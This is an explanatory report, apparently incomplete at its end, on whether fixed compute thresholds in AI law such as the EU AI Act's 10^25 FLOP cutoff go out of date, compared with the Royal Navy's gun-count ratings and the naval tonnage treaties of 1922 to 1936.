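# Do fixed technical thresholds in AI law go out of date? Warship classes and compute cutoffs compared

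## What technical thresholds are and how they can go out of date

A technical threshold is a number written into a rule, above which the rule applies. In the age of sail, the Royal Navy sorted its larger warships into six classes, called rates, mainly by how many guns they carried. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI models partly by how much computation was used to train them. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and places extra duties on its developer.

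Guns were easy to count, and for a long time the count was a fair guide to which warship would win, but eventually it stopped being one. Critics expect the compute cutoff in AI law to become unreliable too, and some think it already has. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the EU cutoff as outdated and reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. A threshold can go out of date in several ways that need different remedies, and some of those remedies conflict.

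### Why lawmakers count something else

The AI Act's drafters cared about what a model can do and how much harm might follow. Those are harder to measure than computation, so the Act counts the operations used to train the model. A quantity that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that advised Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Such rules are common in law. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra obligations. A bank's assets are listed on its balance sheet, and the failure of a large bank hurts more people, although assets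 do not measure how recklessly a bank lends.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why a law might use training compute instead of testing AI models directly for danger. Good tests take a lot of work, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Most importantly, a test can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate training compute, the total number of operations, before training starts. Developers have good reason to make this estimate, because large runs tie up tens of thousands of chips. Having the figure early matters if the law requires precautions during training, such as guarding the unfinished model against theft. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips can see how much they ran without seeing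 the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a run ten times larger about $70 million.

The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to make the model better at practical tasks, and greater ability tends to bring more risk. These links are imperfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, good enough for a first filter but not for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

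### How to estimate training compute

A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. It does this trillions of times. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

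FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast hardware can perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the speedometer reading. The two are easy to confuse, and some rules limit the total while others limit the speed.

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives developers the usual rule of thumb:

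training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to find out how each parameter should change. The rule suits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

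Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is below the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, so the true total for a model that close could be on either side.

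A second way to calculate the same figure is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 5,000 of them would need about thirteen weeks to perform 6 × 10^24 operations.

Parameter count alone would be a poor substitute for total training compute. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters, 600 million, but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, over 70 percent more.

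### Drift, unmeasured power and building to the limit

A housing association might have a rule, written before LEDs, that requires permission for any outdoor lamp above 60 watts because bright lamps annoy the neighbours. A 60-watt bulb gave a modest glow at the time, but an LED gives the same light for about nine watts. The owner of a 50-watt LED floodlight can now light up the whole street without permission and still comply with the rule, whose wording has not changed. This is **drift**, in which the same number comes to stand for a different level of capability.

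In AI, drift comes from rising algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years at the low end of that range and in about seven months at the high end.

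A pub quiz might put every team of more than four people in the top division, on the assumption that larger teams know more answers. A couple with a smartphone could then easily win the lower division. Headcount has not drifted, since four people still know about as much as they used to. The couple won because of their phone, which the organisers never counted. This report calls such an advantage an **unmeasured source of power**.

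AI models can gain capability in several ways that a training compute threshold counts little or not at all. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a training threshold does not count this inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes this from efficiency gains, because better algorithms reduce the training compute a capability needs, whereas longer computation at the time of use adds capability with no further training. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute that went into the stronger model does not count towards the new model's total. Models can also be refined after the main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that such refinements could be worth up to five to twenty times more training compute, while fine-tuning,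 one such refinement, usually used around 1 percent of the compute of the main run. The EU total includes fine-tuning, but an extra 1 percent reflects very little of a gain that large.

The remaining failure is **building to the limit**, which, unlike drift, requires somebody to know the rule and design around it. Suppose a town charges a fee for garden sheds larger than ten square metres. Within a year, the local builder offers many sheds of 9.9 square metres, some with an upper floor.

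Heim and Koessler think training compute is fairly hard to manipulate, because with a given method, a developer who uses less of it to stay under the threshold gets a worse model. Other measures are easier to manipulate, since a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test, or remove parameters without losing much ability. This is true while the method stays fixed, but a developer who can recover the lost ability through sources the threshold doesn't measure, such as distillation or inference compute, gives up much less by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

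The distinction matters because each problem needs a different fix. A regulator can correct drift by changing the number, at least for a while. But when a model's power comes from something other than training compute, the regulator has to measure something else, because no cutoff in training operations will capture it. The California group advised policymakers to keep the means of changing both the metric and its value. If designers build to the limit, a new number helps only until they adjust to it, and officials may need the discretion to cover a model that falls below the threshold.

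### Dangerous, or merely the most advanced?

A regulator can set a threshold to catch models that are dangerous in absolute terms, however advanced other models are, or to catch the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time. The two groups may be the same when the regulator sets the threshold, but they may not stay the same for long.

Suppose training a model that can plan a serious cyberattack takes 10^26 FLOP, and only three developers train on that scale. A threshold of 10^26 then serves both aims, covering models with that dangerous skill and identifying the leading developers. Four years later, better algorithms have cut the requirement to 10^25. Dozens of firms can now build a model with the same skill while staying below the threshold, so it no longer reliably detects that danger. But if the three leading developers have moved up to 10^27 while everyone else remains below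 10^26, the threshold still covers exactly the frontier models, which are more capable than those it covered at the start.

Conversely, if chips get cheaper and budgets grow, many developers will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders. The threshold will then no longer distinguish frontier models from the rest, even if every model above it is dangerous.

Whether an outdated threshold should be raised or lowered therefore depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* is concerned with catastrophic danger, and argues that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The EU's threshold is more relative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it represents capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as those models grow. The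 AI Act partly mixes the two aims, however, because it labels the models above its threshold as posing "systemic risk", which sounds like a claim about harm.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate at which algorithms improve only as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, even on the absolute view. If defences get better, or if models that looked worrying turn out to be harmless, the right threshold may fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise.

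### Ceilings and triggers

Rules also differ in what happens when a threshold is exceeded. Some thresholds are ceilings. American law, for example, bars manufacturers from selling children's products that contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. Others are triggers, such as the $250 billion figure for banks. A bank may grow past that size, but it then faces closer supervision.

The EU's compute threshold is a trigger. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may also argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can agree. AI ceilings exist mainly as proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute thresholds as a basis for pausing AI development, but concedes that progress would soon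 make any fixed threshold outdated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses "compute caps", which would work through physical limits on how chips connect to one another.

A crude proxy does less damage in a trigger than in a ceiling. If a trigger covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork, but a ceiling would force it to give up the model. Designers therefore have a much stronger motive to build right up to a ceiling. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s set ceilings, so shipbuilders' behavior under them is weak evidence of how AI companies will behave when crossing a threshold means more work.

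Other parts of the naval record may apply better to AI. The histories of warship classes are finished, so they show why a number failed and how long that took, though the pace of shipbuilding is no guide to the pace of AI research. Export limits on computers are a closer parallel, since governments have set and reset numbers for computing power since the early 1990s, and their record shows how well officials keep up. The texts of AI laws establish what counts towards a threshold and who may change it. Estimates of algorithmic progress indicate how quickly a threshold goes out of date, but they do not capture everything a model gains after training. The most direct way to find out whether a threshold still marks the frontier is to count the models on each side of it and see where the best ones fall. How legislators should respond depends partly on how they weigh a missed danger against a needless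 burden, and experts disagree about that.

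## How the Royal Navy's gun count stopped measuring a ship's power, 1677 to 1861

The six rates began as pay grades. In 1626 Charles I's government drew up a table of monthly wages that divided ships into six rates by crew size. From about 1660 officials sorted ships instead by the number of carriage guns, which were heavy guns on wheeled wooden mounts. They left swivel guns, which fired half-pound balls at people, out of the count.

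The change made little practical difference at first, because each gun needed a certain number of men to work it. Once officials knew a ship's rate, they knew roughly how many sailors it needed, how much to budget for food and pay, and how senior its captain should be. They also knew whether it belonged to the first three rates, which were strong enough for the line of battle, the single file in which large fleets fought. Frigates, faster ships with one main gun deck, came to fill most of the fifth and sixth rates and did jobs such as escorting convoys.

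In 1677 Samuel Pepys, then Secretary to the Admiralty, fixed the number of men and guns for every rate. J. R. Tanner's 1920 lectures quote the official description of this scheme as a "solemn, universal, and unalterable adjustment". For a while the rates were a good guide to strength. Between 1660 and 1688 the navy grew only from 156 vessels to 173, but by Tanner's figures the number in the top three rates almost doubled, from 30 to 59, and the total number of guns rose by half.

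Officials had other measures of a ship besides its gun count, but its rate reduced them all to a single number. The Bodleian Libraries' *An establishment, or list, of the number of men*, which the navy's commissioners gave the king in June 1677, also covers the guns' type and weight and the ships' tonnage.

The navy revised the supposedly unalterable scheme in 1714, 1721, 1760, 1782, 1801 and 1817, mostly by raising the gun counts. Pepys's first rates had 90 to 100 guns, while those of 1801 had 100 to 120. In 1756 the navy also stopped treating 50-gun ships as fit for the line of battle, because the ships they would have to face had grown. These changes kept the classes roughly in step with the strongest ships of the day, much as a regulator might raise a compute threshold to keep it at the frontier.

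Attempts to fix the design of ships within each rate went worse. According to the Admiralty's *Naval Pay* (1817), a memorial to the Prince Regent about rates, crews and wages, the Admiralty complained in 1745 that ships of the same rate were so unequal that one could not use another's stores. A committee of admirals and shipbuilders worked out a complete standard and firmly rejected a suggestion to build ships with 74 guns on two and a half decks. The king approved the standard in 1746. Soon afterwards the navy captured a French ship, the Invincible, and found it larger than British ships of 90 guns. By 1748 the Admiralty was asking for permission to depart from its new standard, and the 74-gun ship later became the mainstay of the British line.

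### The carronade

In 1779 the Carron Company, a Scottish ironworks, cast a new kind of gun called the carronade, apparently invented by General Robert Melville. Guns were named for the weight of the ball they fired, and the first carronade was a 68-pounder. William James, whose *Naval History of Great Britain* first appeared in the 1820s, records that it was shorter than the navy's 4-pounder and slightly lighter than its 12-pounder. A captain could therefore fire very heavy shot from parts of a ship that could not bear a long gun of the same calibre, though only at short range.

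The Board of Ordnance, which supplied the guns, and the Navy Board, which managed ships and dockyards, disagreed about whether this trade-off was worthwhile. The Board of Ordnance preferred the older guns because they had a longer range. The Navy Board replied that a vessel able to carry 4-pounders could carry 18-pounder carronades just as easily, and that carronades needed fewer men. It cited the frigate Flora, whose boatswain had kept a carronade firing with only a boy to help him.

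In July 1779 the Admiralty approved a plan to add carronades to nearly every class. Shipyards cut new gunports in the raised decks at the bow and stern, some of which had carried no guns before. Under the plan, a 38-gun frigate would have 48 guns and a 44-gun ship would have 54. The smallest sloops on the list would go from 14 guns to 22, and the weight of shot they could fire from one side would more than double. By January 1781 the navy had 604 carronades in use.

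The official gun numbers stayed the same. James writes that carronades counted no more toward a ship's rated force than "the muskets in the arm-chest", while long guns still counted, however small. In 1780 the 74-gun Canada received two more long 18-pounders and became a 76, but when it received two 68-pounder carronades in 1794, it remained a 76. The 50-gun Leander exchanged two 24-pounder carronades for two long 6-pounders. This cut the pair's combined weight of shot from 48 pounds to 12, but the navy raised the Leander's rating to 52 guns.

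Officials usually counted carronades when these were a small ship's main armament, but for most larger ships the gun count left out the power that carronades added. Nobody had designed the carronade to get around the rating system, and nobody had reason to, because a higher rate brought a ship's officers better pay and no restrictions.

### HMS Rainbow

At the end of 1781, as an experiment, the Navy Board ordered dockyard workers to replace all the long guns on the Rainbow, an old 44-gun ship, with large carronades. James lists the ship's guns before and after the refit.

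| | Old armament | New armament, 1782 |
|---|---|---|
| First gun deck | 20 long 18-pounders | 20 68-pounder carronades |
| Second gun deck | 22 long 12-pounders | 22 42-pounder carronades |
| Quarterdeck (raised deck at the stern) | none | 4 32-pounder carronades |
| Forecastle (raised deck at the bow) | 2 long 6-pounders | 2 32-pounder carronades |
| Total guns | 44 | 48 |
| Broadside | 318 lb | 1,238 lb |

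A broadside is the total weight of shot that the guns on one side of a ship fire together. With half the guns on each side, the old figure is

(20 × 18 + 22 × 12 + 2 × 6) ÷ 2 = 318 pounds

and the new one is

(20 × 68 + 22 × 42 + 6 × 32) ÷ 2 = 1,238 pounds

The number of guns rose by 9 percent, while the broadside became about 3.9 times as heavy. Even a count that included every carronade would have shown almost none of that increase in weight.

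In September 1782 the Rainbow met the Hébé, a large French frigate with 40 guns. By James's conversion of French weights, the Hébé's broadside was about 325 English pounds, almost the same as the Rainbow's before the refit. The Rainbow opened fire with a 32-pounder on its forecastle. The French captain saw the size of the shot, concluded that the guns on the main decks must be larger, fired one broadside for the honour of the flag and surrendered. The encounter shows how much weight of shot mattered to a professional officer, but it did not test the carronades in a real fight.

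Broadside weight is also a flawed measure, because it ignores range. In March 1814 two British ships, Phoebe and Cherub, fought the American frigate Essex off Valparaíso in Chile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Essex had forty 32-pounder carronades and only six long guns, which works out at a broadside of nearly 700 pounds. The gun list for the Phoebe in History of War's *Battle of Valparaiso, 28 March 1814* comes to about 480 pounds. The American captain, David Porter, had protested against the carronades before the battle, and the U.S. Navy quotes his warning that a weaker ship with long guns could "take a position out of reach of our carronades" and destroy the Essex from there.

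The British captains did much as Porter had feared. The Naval History and Heritage Command calculates that at long range they could fire 288 pounds of metal per broadside against the Essex's 72. The battle is an imperfect comparison because the Essex faced two opponents and had just lost a topmast in a gust of wind. But most of its broadside was useless at the distance the British chose, a weakness that neither the number of its guns nor the weight of their shot reflected.

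### The reform of 1817

By the end of the Napoleonic Wars, ships' official gun counts differed widely from the number of guns they carried. The Admiralty went through the fleet class by class in its memorial.

| Official number of guns | Guns actually carried |
|---|---|
| 98 | more than 100 |
| 50 | 58, or 60 and more |
| 40 | 50 |
| 38 | 46 or more |
| 36 | 44 in most cases |
| 32 | 46 or 48 in some cases |

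The gap between a ship's official number and the guns it carried varied so much that the numbers no longer put ships in the right order. Some frigates rated at 32 guns carried more than others rated at 36 or 38. At the top of the list, the Hibernia carried as many guns as the 120-gun Caledonia but was rated at 110. The San Josef carried ten fewer guns than the Hibernia but had a higher number. Every second rate had more guns than the St George, which was a first rate. Most of the 74s were among the few ships whose numbers were still accurate.

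The Admiralty said it was worried about reputation. In Britain's recent wars with France and the United States, both sides had reported their victories by the number of guns. If the navy announced that a British 38-gun frigate had captured a foreign 44-gun one, when the British ship was at least as strong, foreigners might "accuse us of misrepresentation". The Admiralty insisted that nobody had meant to deceive, but called the practice unworthy of the navy.

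Its remedy was to count every gun and carronade on the main decks, the quarterdeck and the forecastle. It also redrew the rates so that all three-deckers became first rates and two-deckers with 80 guns or more became second rates. The third to sixth rates started at 70, 50, 36 and 24 guns respectively.

The reform corrected the embarrassing undercount by including carronades, but a 68-pounder carronade still counted the same as a long 6-pounder. Under the new rules, the Rainbow would have gone from 44 guns to 48 and stayed in the fifth rate, even though its broadside was nearly four times as heavy as before.

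The new rules also came 38 years after carronades entered the navy in 1779. The Admiralty preferred to date the problem from 1793, when carronades began to spread through the whole fleet, which makes the delay 24 years. Britain was at war for most of that period, and the Admiralty argued that it could not have rebuilt the system during the fighting. That is plausible, but the fleet's armament also changed fastest during war.

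### A bad measure of force that was still useful

James partly excuses the old numbers because they may have been meant only for the civilian side of the navy, where they still worked. Adding carronades to a ship did not change the size of its official crew, the size of its masts, or the supplies its boatswain and carpenter needed. An official deciding how much rope to send to a 38-gun frigate was better off with the old number than with one that rose with each added carronade. James concedes that the Board of Ordnance had more cause for complaint, because the powder and shot a ship needed did depend on its guns.

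The excuse is fair for carronades, but the Admiralty's memorial shows that the rates were also no longer serving some of their administrative purposes. The six rates were supposed to determine each ship's crew size, yet by 1817 the navy used 29 crew sizes across them, seven in the third rate alone. Its 74-gun ships had recently had at least seven arrangements of masts and rigging, so seven ships of the same class might be unable to share spare sails. Captured ships and improved designs had caused this variety. The Admiralty did not think it could ever restore complete uniformity, but it proposed cutting the 29 crew sizes to 13 or 14.

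The rates worked best for setting pay. Under the 1817 proposals a captain would earn £800 a year in a first rate, £700 in a second and so on down to £400 in a fifth. Used this way, a ship's rate could have little to do with its fighting power. The royal yachts were small and carried hardly any guns, but the Admiralty classed one as a second rate and the others as third rates, following an old custom that gave them senior captains. Everybody involved knew that these ratings indicated rank rather than force.

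A class can therefore be a poor guide to power and still be useful for other purposes. It causes problems when people keep using it to judge power, as the writers of victory reports did.

### Steam, armour and HMS Warrior

In 1856 the navy partly returned to rating ships by crew size. The Admiralty's *Queen's Regulations* (1861) set out the revised scheme. A first rate had at least 110 guns or a crew of at least 1,000. A third rate had between 60 and 80 guns or a crew of between 600 and 800. For fourth and fifth rates, the regulations used only crew size. They also let the Admiralty reclassify any ship whenever it thought fit.

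Gun counts understated the power of steam frigates, which now carried a few very large guns. Crew size helped correct this because these ships needed big crews. *Our Screw Steam Navy* (1858), by a retired naval man who signed himself Theseus, lists the 40-gun frigate Mersey at 3,726 tons. The Duke of Wellington, a three-decker with 131 guns, was only slightly larger at 3,759 tons. It had more than three times as many guns, but its broadside of 2,360 pounds was only about 1.7 times the Mersey's, if the Mersey's guns were all 68-pounders, as Theseus had heard.

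Theseus was not impressed by the new frigates. They were meant to use their speed to stay at a distance and fire on the enemy with heavy guns, but long-range fire from ships had seldom worked in the recent war with Russia. Theseus thought no captain of the Mersey would willingly fight the Duke of Wellington at close quarters. Yet the same article predicted that heavy frigates would join the line of battle in any future fleet action, because they were a match for the smaller two-deckers. An informed observer in 1858 could see that the gun count was misleading and still be unsure which ships it undervalued.

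HMS Warrior, which entered service in 1861, showed much more clearly that gun count no longer measured a ship's power. Built in response to the French armoured ship Gloire, it had an iron hull and a steam engine that drove it at about 14 knots. Iron plates 4.5 inches thick protected the middle of the ship, and no naval gun of the time could pierce them. Royal Museums Greenwich's *H.M.S. Warrior The first iron sea-going Armour-plated frigate* explains that the Warrior was a frigate by the old rules because its 40 guns were on a single deck, although it was superior to any other warship afloat. The navy used its crew of about 700 to class it as a third rate, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, so it still ranked below every wooden three-decker in the fleet.

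Weighing the broadside would not have put this right. From the guns that the reference site Navypedia lists, the Warrior's broadside comes to about 1,500 pounds, well short of the Duke of Wellington's 2,360:

(26 × 68 + 10 × 110 + 4 × 40) ÷ 2 = 1,514 pounds

The Warrior had two advantages over the three-decker that did not depend on the number or size of its guns. Its armour kept out the three-decker's shot, while the three-decker's wooden sides could not keep out the Warrior's. The Warrior's engine also let it choose the distance at which they fought.

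Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Warrior (1860)* notes that the ship never fired a shot in battle, so the case for its superiority rests on what was known about guns and armour. Its lead was also short. By 1863 some guns could pierce its plates, and in 1881 the navy reclassified it as an armoured cruiser.

Politicians were still counting the old classes when the Warrior was nearly finished. In April 1861, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP William Lindsay compared Britain's 67 steam ships of the line, built or under construction, with France's 37. Lindsay knew that the comparison was losing its point. He was supporting a motion to stop spending money on wooden ships of the line, and he described the Warrior as equal to two Gloires. Another speaker in Hansard thought that explosive shells, which gunners had learned to fire horizontally some twenty years before,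 had made wooden battleships obsolete even before any armoured ship went to sea.

### Broadside weight, then tonnage

Until the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, the United States Navy classed its sailing frigates by their number of guns. During the war it began to rate ships by the weight of their broadsides instead. A typical first rate fired about 2,600 pounds of shot and a typical third rate about 430. Broadside weight would have reflected the power of the Rainbow, but not that of the Essex or the Warrior.

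By 1875 the Americans had switched to tonnage. A ship's size limits how much armour, coal, machinery and weaponry it can carry, so tonnage reflects some of what a gun count leaves out. But tonnage can also mislead. James had pointed out decades earlier that the Rainbow, at 831 tons, was far more heavily armed than the Hébé, at 1,063. Two other British ships, the Blenheim and the Triumph, were within two tons of each other, but one had 98 guns and the other had 74.

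The American scheme also needed two tonnage scales. An armoured ship had to reach 8,000 tons to be a first rate, but an unarmoured one only 4,000, so officials had to know which kind of ship it was before they could rate it by tonnage.

### Whose guns the records counted

Most of this evidence comes from British records, and James explains how they mislead. When British officers captured an enemy ship, they counted the guns they found on board, but for their own ship they gave the official number, which left out the carronades. In 1780, for example, the Flora captured the French frigate Nymphe, and the Flora's captain reported 36 British guns against 32 French ones. James found that the Flora had at least 42, and a French account put the number at 44. A British naval chronicler likewise described the Rainbow's capture of the Hébé as a victory of 44 guns over 40, which would lead a reader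 to conclude that the French captain was a coward.

Such reports understated the strength of one side, so using them to test whether gun numbers predicted victory would give a distorted answer. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American frigates of the Constitution class also carried more guns than their rating, 56 to 60 rather than 44. Even the size of a shot is hard to compare between navies, because each country used its own pound. By James's conversions, a Danish 36-pounder fired a heavier ball than a Russian 42-pounder.

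The archive shows what officials counted, what they left out and how long they took to change the rules. It can't establish how often a better number would have predicted the winner of a battle, because crews, weather and range varied along with the guns. The stakes were also lower than in a law that restricts what people may build. The navy could tolerate wrong numbers for a generation because it used a ship's rate mainly to set wages, crews and stores. In 1922, by contrast, governments agreed to limit their most powerful warships, which they defined by tonnage and gun calibre, so those measurements determined which ships a country could have at all.

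## Tonnage and gun limits in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, and the rise of the carrier

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships at great expense. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop and naming the ships each navy should scrap. In February 1922 the three countries, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their fleets. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the official report by New Zealand's representative, Sir John Salmond, shows how much the first three gave up. The Americans agreed to dispose of thirty capital ships, a term covering battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Fifteen were unfinished, and the government had already spent $332 million on those. Britain gave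 up twenty ships and Japan eighteen.

### What the 1922 treaty limited

The delegates measured a ship by its displacement, which equals its weight, and by the calibre of its guns, which is the width of the bore. Under the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun of more than 8 inches. An aircraft carrier was a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", with a deck where they could take off and land.

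| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ship | 35,000 tons | 27,000 tons | 10,000 tons |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| Total for the United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no limit |
| Total for the British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no limit |
| Total for Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | no limit |
| Total for France and for Italy | 175,000 tons each | 60,000 tons each | no limit |

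As an exception, each country could have two larger carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, as long as it stayed within its total tonnage limit. It could convert them from unfinished capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap.

Even weight needed a definition, because a ship is much heavier with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Naval Gazing, 2018), an essay on a naval history site, explains that the obvious solution was to weigh every ship with some fixed share of its fuel. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed more fuel than Italian ships that stayed in the Mediterranean. Under a common limit, American ships would have had less weight left for guns and armour. The delegates settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but no fuel or reserve boiler water, although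 no ship ever went to sea in that condition.

Governments also had to tell one another the length, width and draught (depth in the water) of each new capital ship and carrier, and other navies could estimate its weight from these figures. The Naval Gazing essay suggests that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by giving a false draught, but that anything much larger would have been hard to conceal.

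### Why there was no limit on aircraft

The treaty limited the size of carriers, their total tonnage and their guns, but not the number of aircraft they carried. The gun rules were meant to stop a navy from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier. A carrier with any guns larger than 6 inches could have at most ten guns above 5 inches, or eight if it was one of the extra-large ships, not counting anti-aircraft guns.

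The negotiators bargained over how many carriers each country could have. According to *Arms of France*, a January 1922 news report in the online archive Papers Past, the Italian delegate complained that the tonnage on offer would allow only one carrier, when Italy needed two so that one could always be in service. France wanted two for European waters and one for its colonies, and Japan asked for 81,000 tons, enough for three ships of the maximum size. Hughes observed that the requests matched the ratio the powers had already agreed for capital ships.

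Lord Lee, Britain's navy minister, stressed that carriers were still experimental. The treaty therefore let navies replace any carrier that existed in November 1921 at any age, while a capital ship normally had to be twenty years old. It also required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider what technical progress had changed.

Experts at the conference concluded that they could not recommend a maximum number of military aircraft for each country, because owners could easily convert civilian ones for war, as the *Taranaki Daily News* reported in *Air Forces* (1921). A subcommittee also advised against limits on the size or military characteristics of aircraft, according to *Outline Use of Poison Gas*, a report in Utah Digital Newspapers. Navies could also arm merchant ships in wartime. The delegates partly addressed this by banning any peacetime preparation for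 mounting guns on merchant ships, except strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

Limiting the aircraft on each carrier might have been easier than limiting a whole country's aircraft, but governments kept the number each carrier could hold secret. In April 1922, an MP asked how many aeroplanes a 27,000-ton carrier could hold, and the Admiralty's spokesman replied that publishing the figure was not in the public interest (Hansard, 1922).

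In an official report in July 1922, Salmond, one of the delegates, warned that the treaty restricted the battleship but "leaves unrestricted the growth of the most formidable enemy" it might meet. So the delegates were aware of aircraft, but they limited what they could agree on and check.

### Building to the limit

The limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for smaller warships came from the Hawkins class, a group of large cruisers that Britain wanted to keep. Cruisers were fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. Most cruisers built during the war displaced about half the limit and had 6-inch guns. Britain thought it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire, and the other powers would not accept that many, so the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

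All five navies began building cruisers close to both maximums, and these ships became known as "treaty cruisers". A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser would have a weaker ship than a rival that used the full allowance. Because the number of cruisers was not limited, building smaller ones did not earn a navy the right to build more. Chipmakers later did something similar when they designed products just within American export limits.

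The United States was converting two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, into carriers, but could not make them effective within the 33,000-ton limit. Another clause allowed navies to add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to ships they already had. The United States decided that this clause also covered its conversions, so the two ships displaced 36,000 tons each, although official lists gave 33,000 with a footnote.

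The limit on total carrier tonnage shaped the next American designs too. At their official weight, the two conversions used 66,000 of the permitted 135,000 tons:

135,000 − 66,000 = 69,000 tons

69,000 ÷ 5 = 13,800 tons

The navy planned five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. The first, the Ranger, entered service in 1934 at about 14,500 tons and was a disappointment, so the navy made the next two, the Yorktown and the Enterprise, larger, at about 19,800 tons each. That left just under 15,000 tons of the allowance, which is why the next carrier, the Wasp, displaced only 14,700 tons.

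Japan exploited a gap at the lower end of the scale. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count towards a country's total. Britain's navy minister, William Bridgeman, confirmed this in reply to an MP in February 1928 (Hansard, 1928). In 1929 Japan began building the Ryujo, a carrier of about 8,000 tons that would use none of its allowance.

### The repairs of 1930

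The five powers met in London in 1930, three years after an attempt to limit cruisers failed at Geneva. Their new treaty closed the gap by redefining a carrier as any warship designed to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The Ryujo now counted toward Japan's carrier limit, so its designers had less reason to keep it small. They added a second hangar, which roughly doubled its capacity to 48 aircraft. The ship was dangerously top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it twice.

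The treaty powers corrected the definition after eight years, before anyone had finished a ship that used the gap. The Royal Navy had taken 38 years to start counting carronades. But the new treaty made an exception for cruisers with landing decks, which did not count as carriers if they had another main purpose. Navies could fit landing decks to up to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage. The United States considered building these cruisers but never did.

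For the United States, Britain and Japan, the treaty also set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with smaller guns. Japan could have only twelve of the larger-gunned cruisers, against eighteen for the United States and fifteen for Britain, but it could also have 100,450 tons of the smaller-gunned ones.

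Japan then built the Mogami class. Each ship had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which complied with the treaty's calibre rule, on mountings large enough for the navy to replace them with 8-inch guns later. Japan announced a displacement of 8,500 tons, but the real figure was much higher, and Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violator of the treaty's tonnage limit. Once the treaties had expired, Japan rearmed all four ships with ten 8-inch guns each. The design had let Japan prepare more heavy cruisers than the treaty allowed.

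### New classes and an escalator clause

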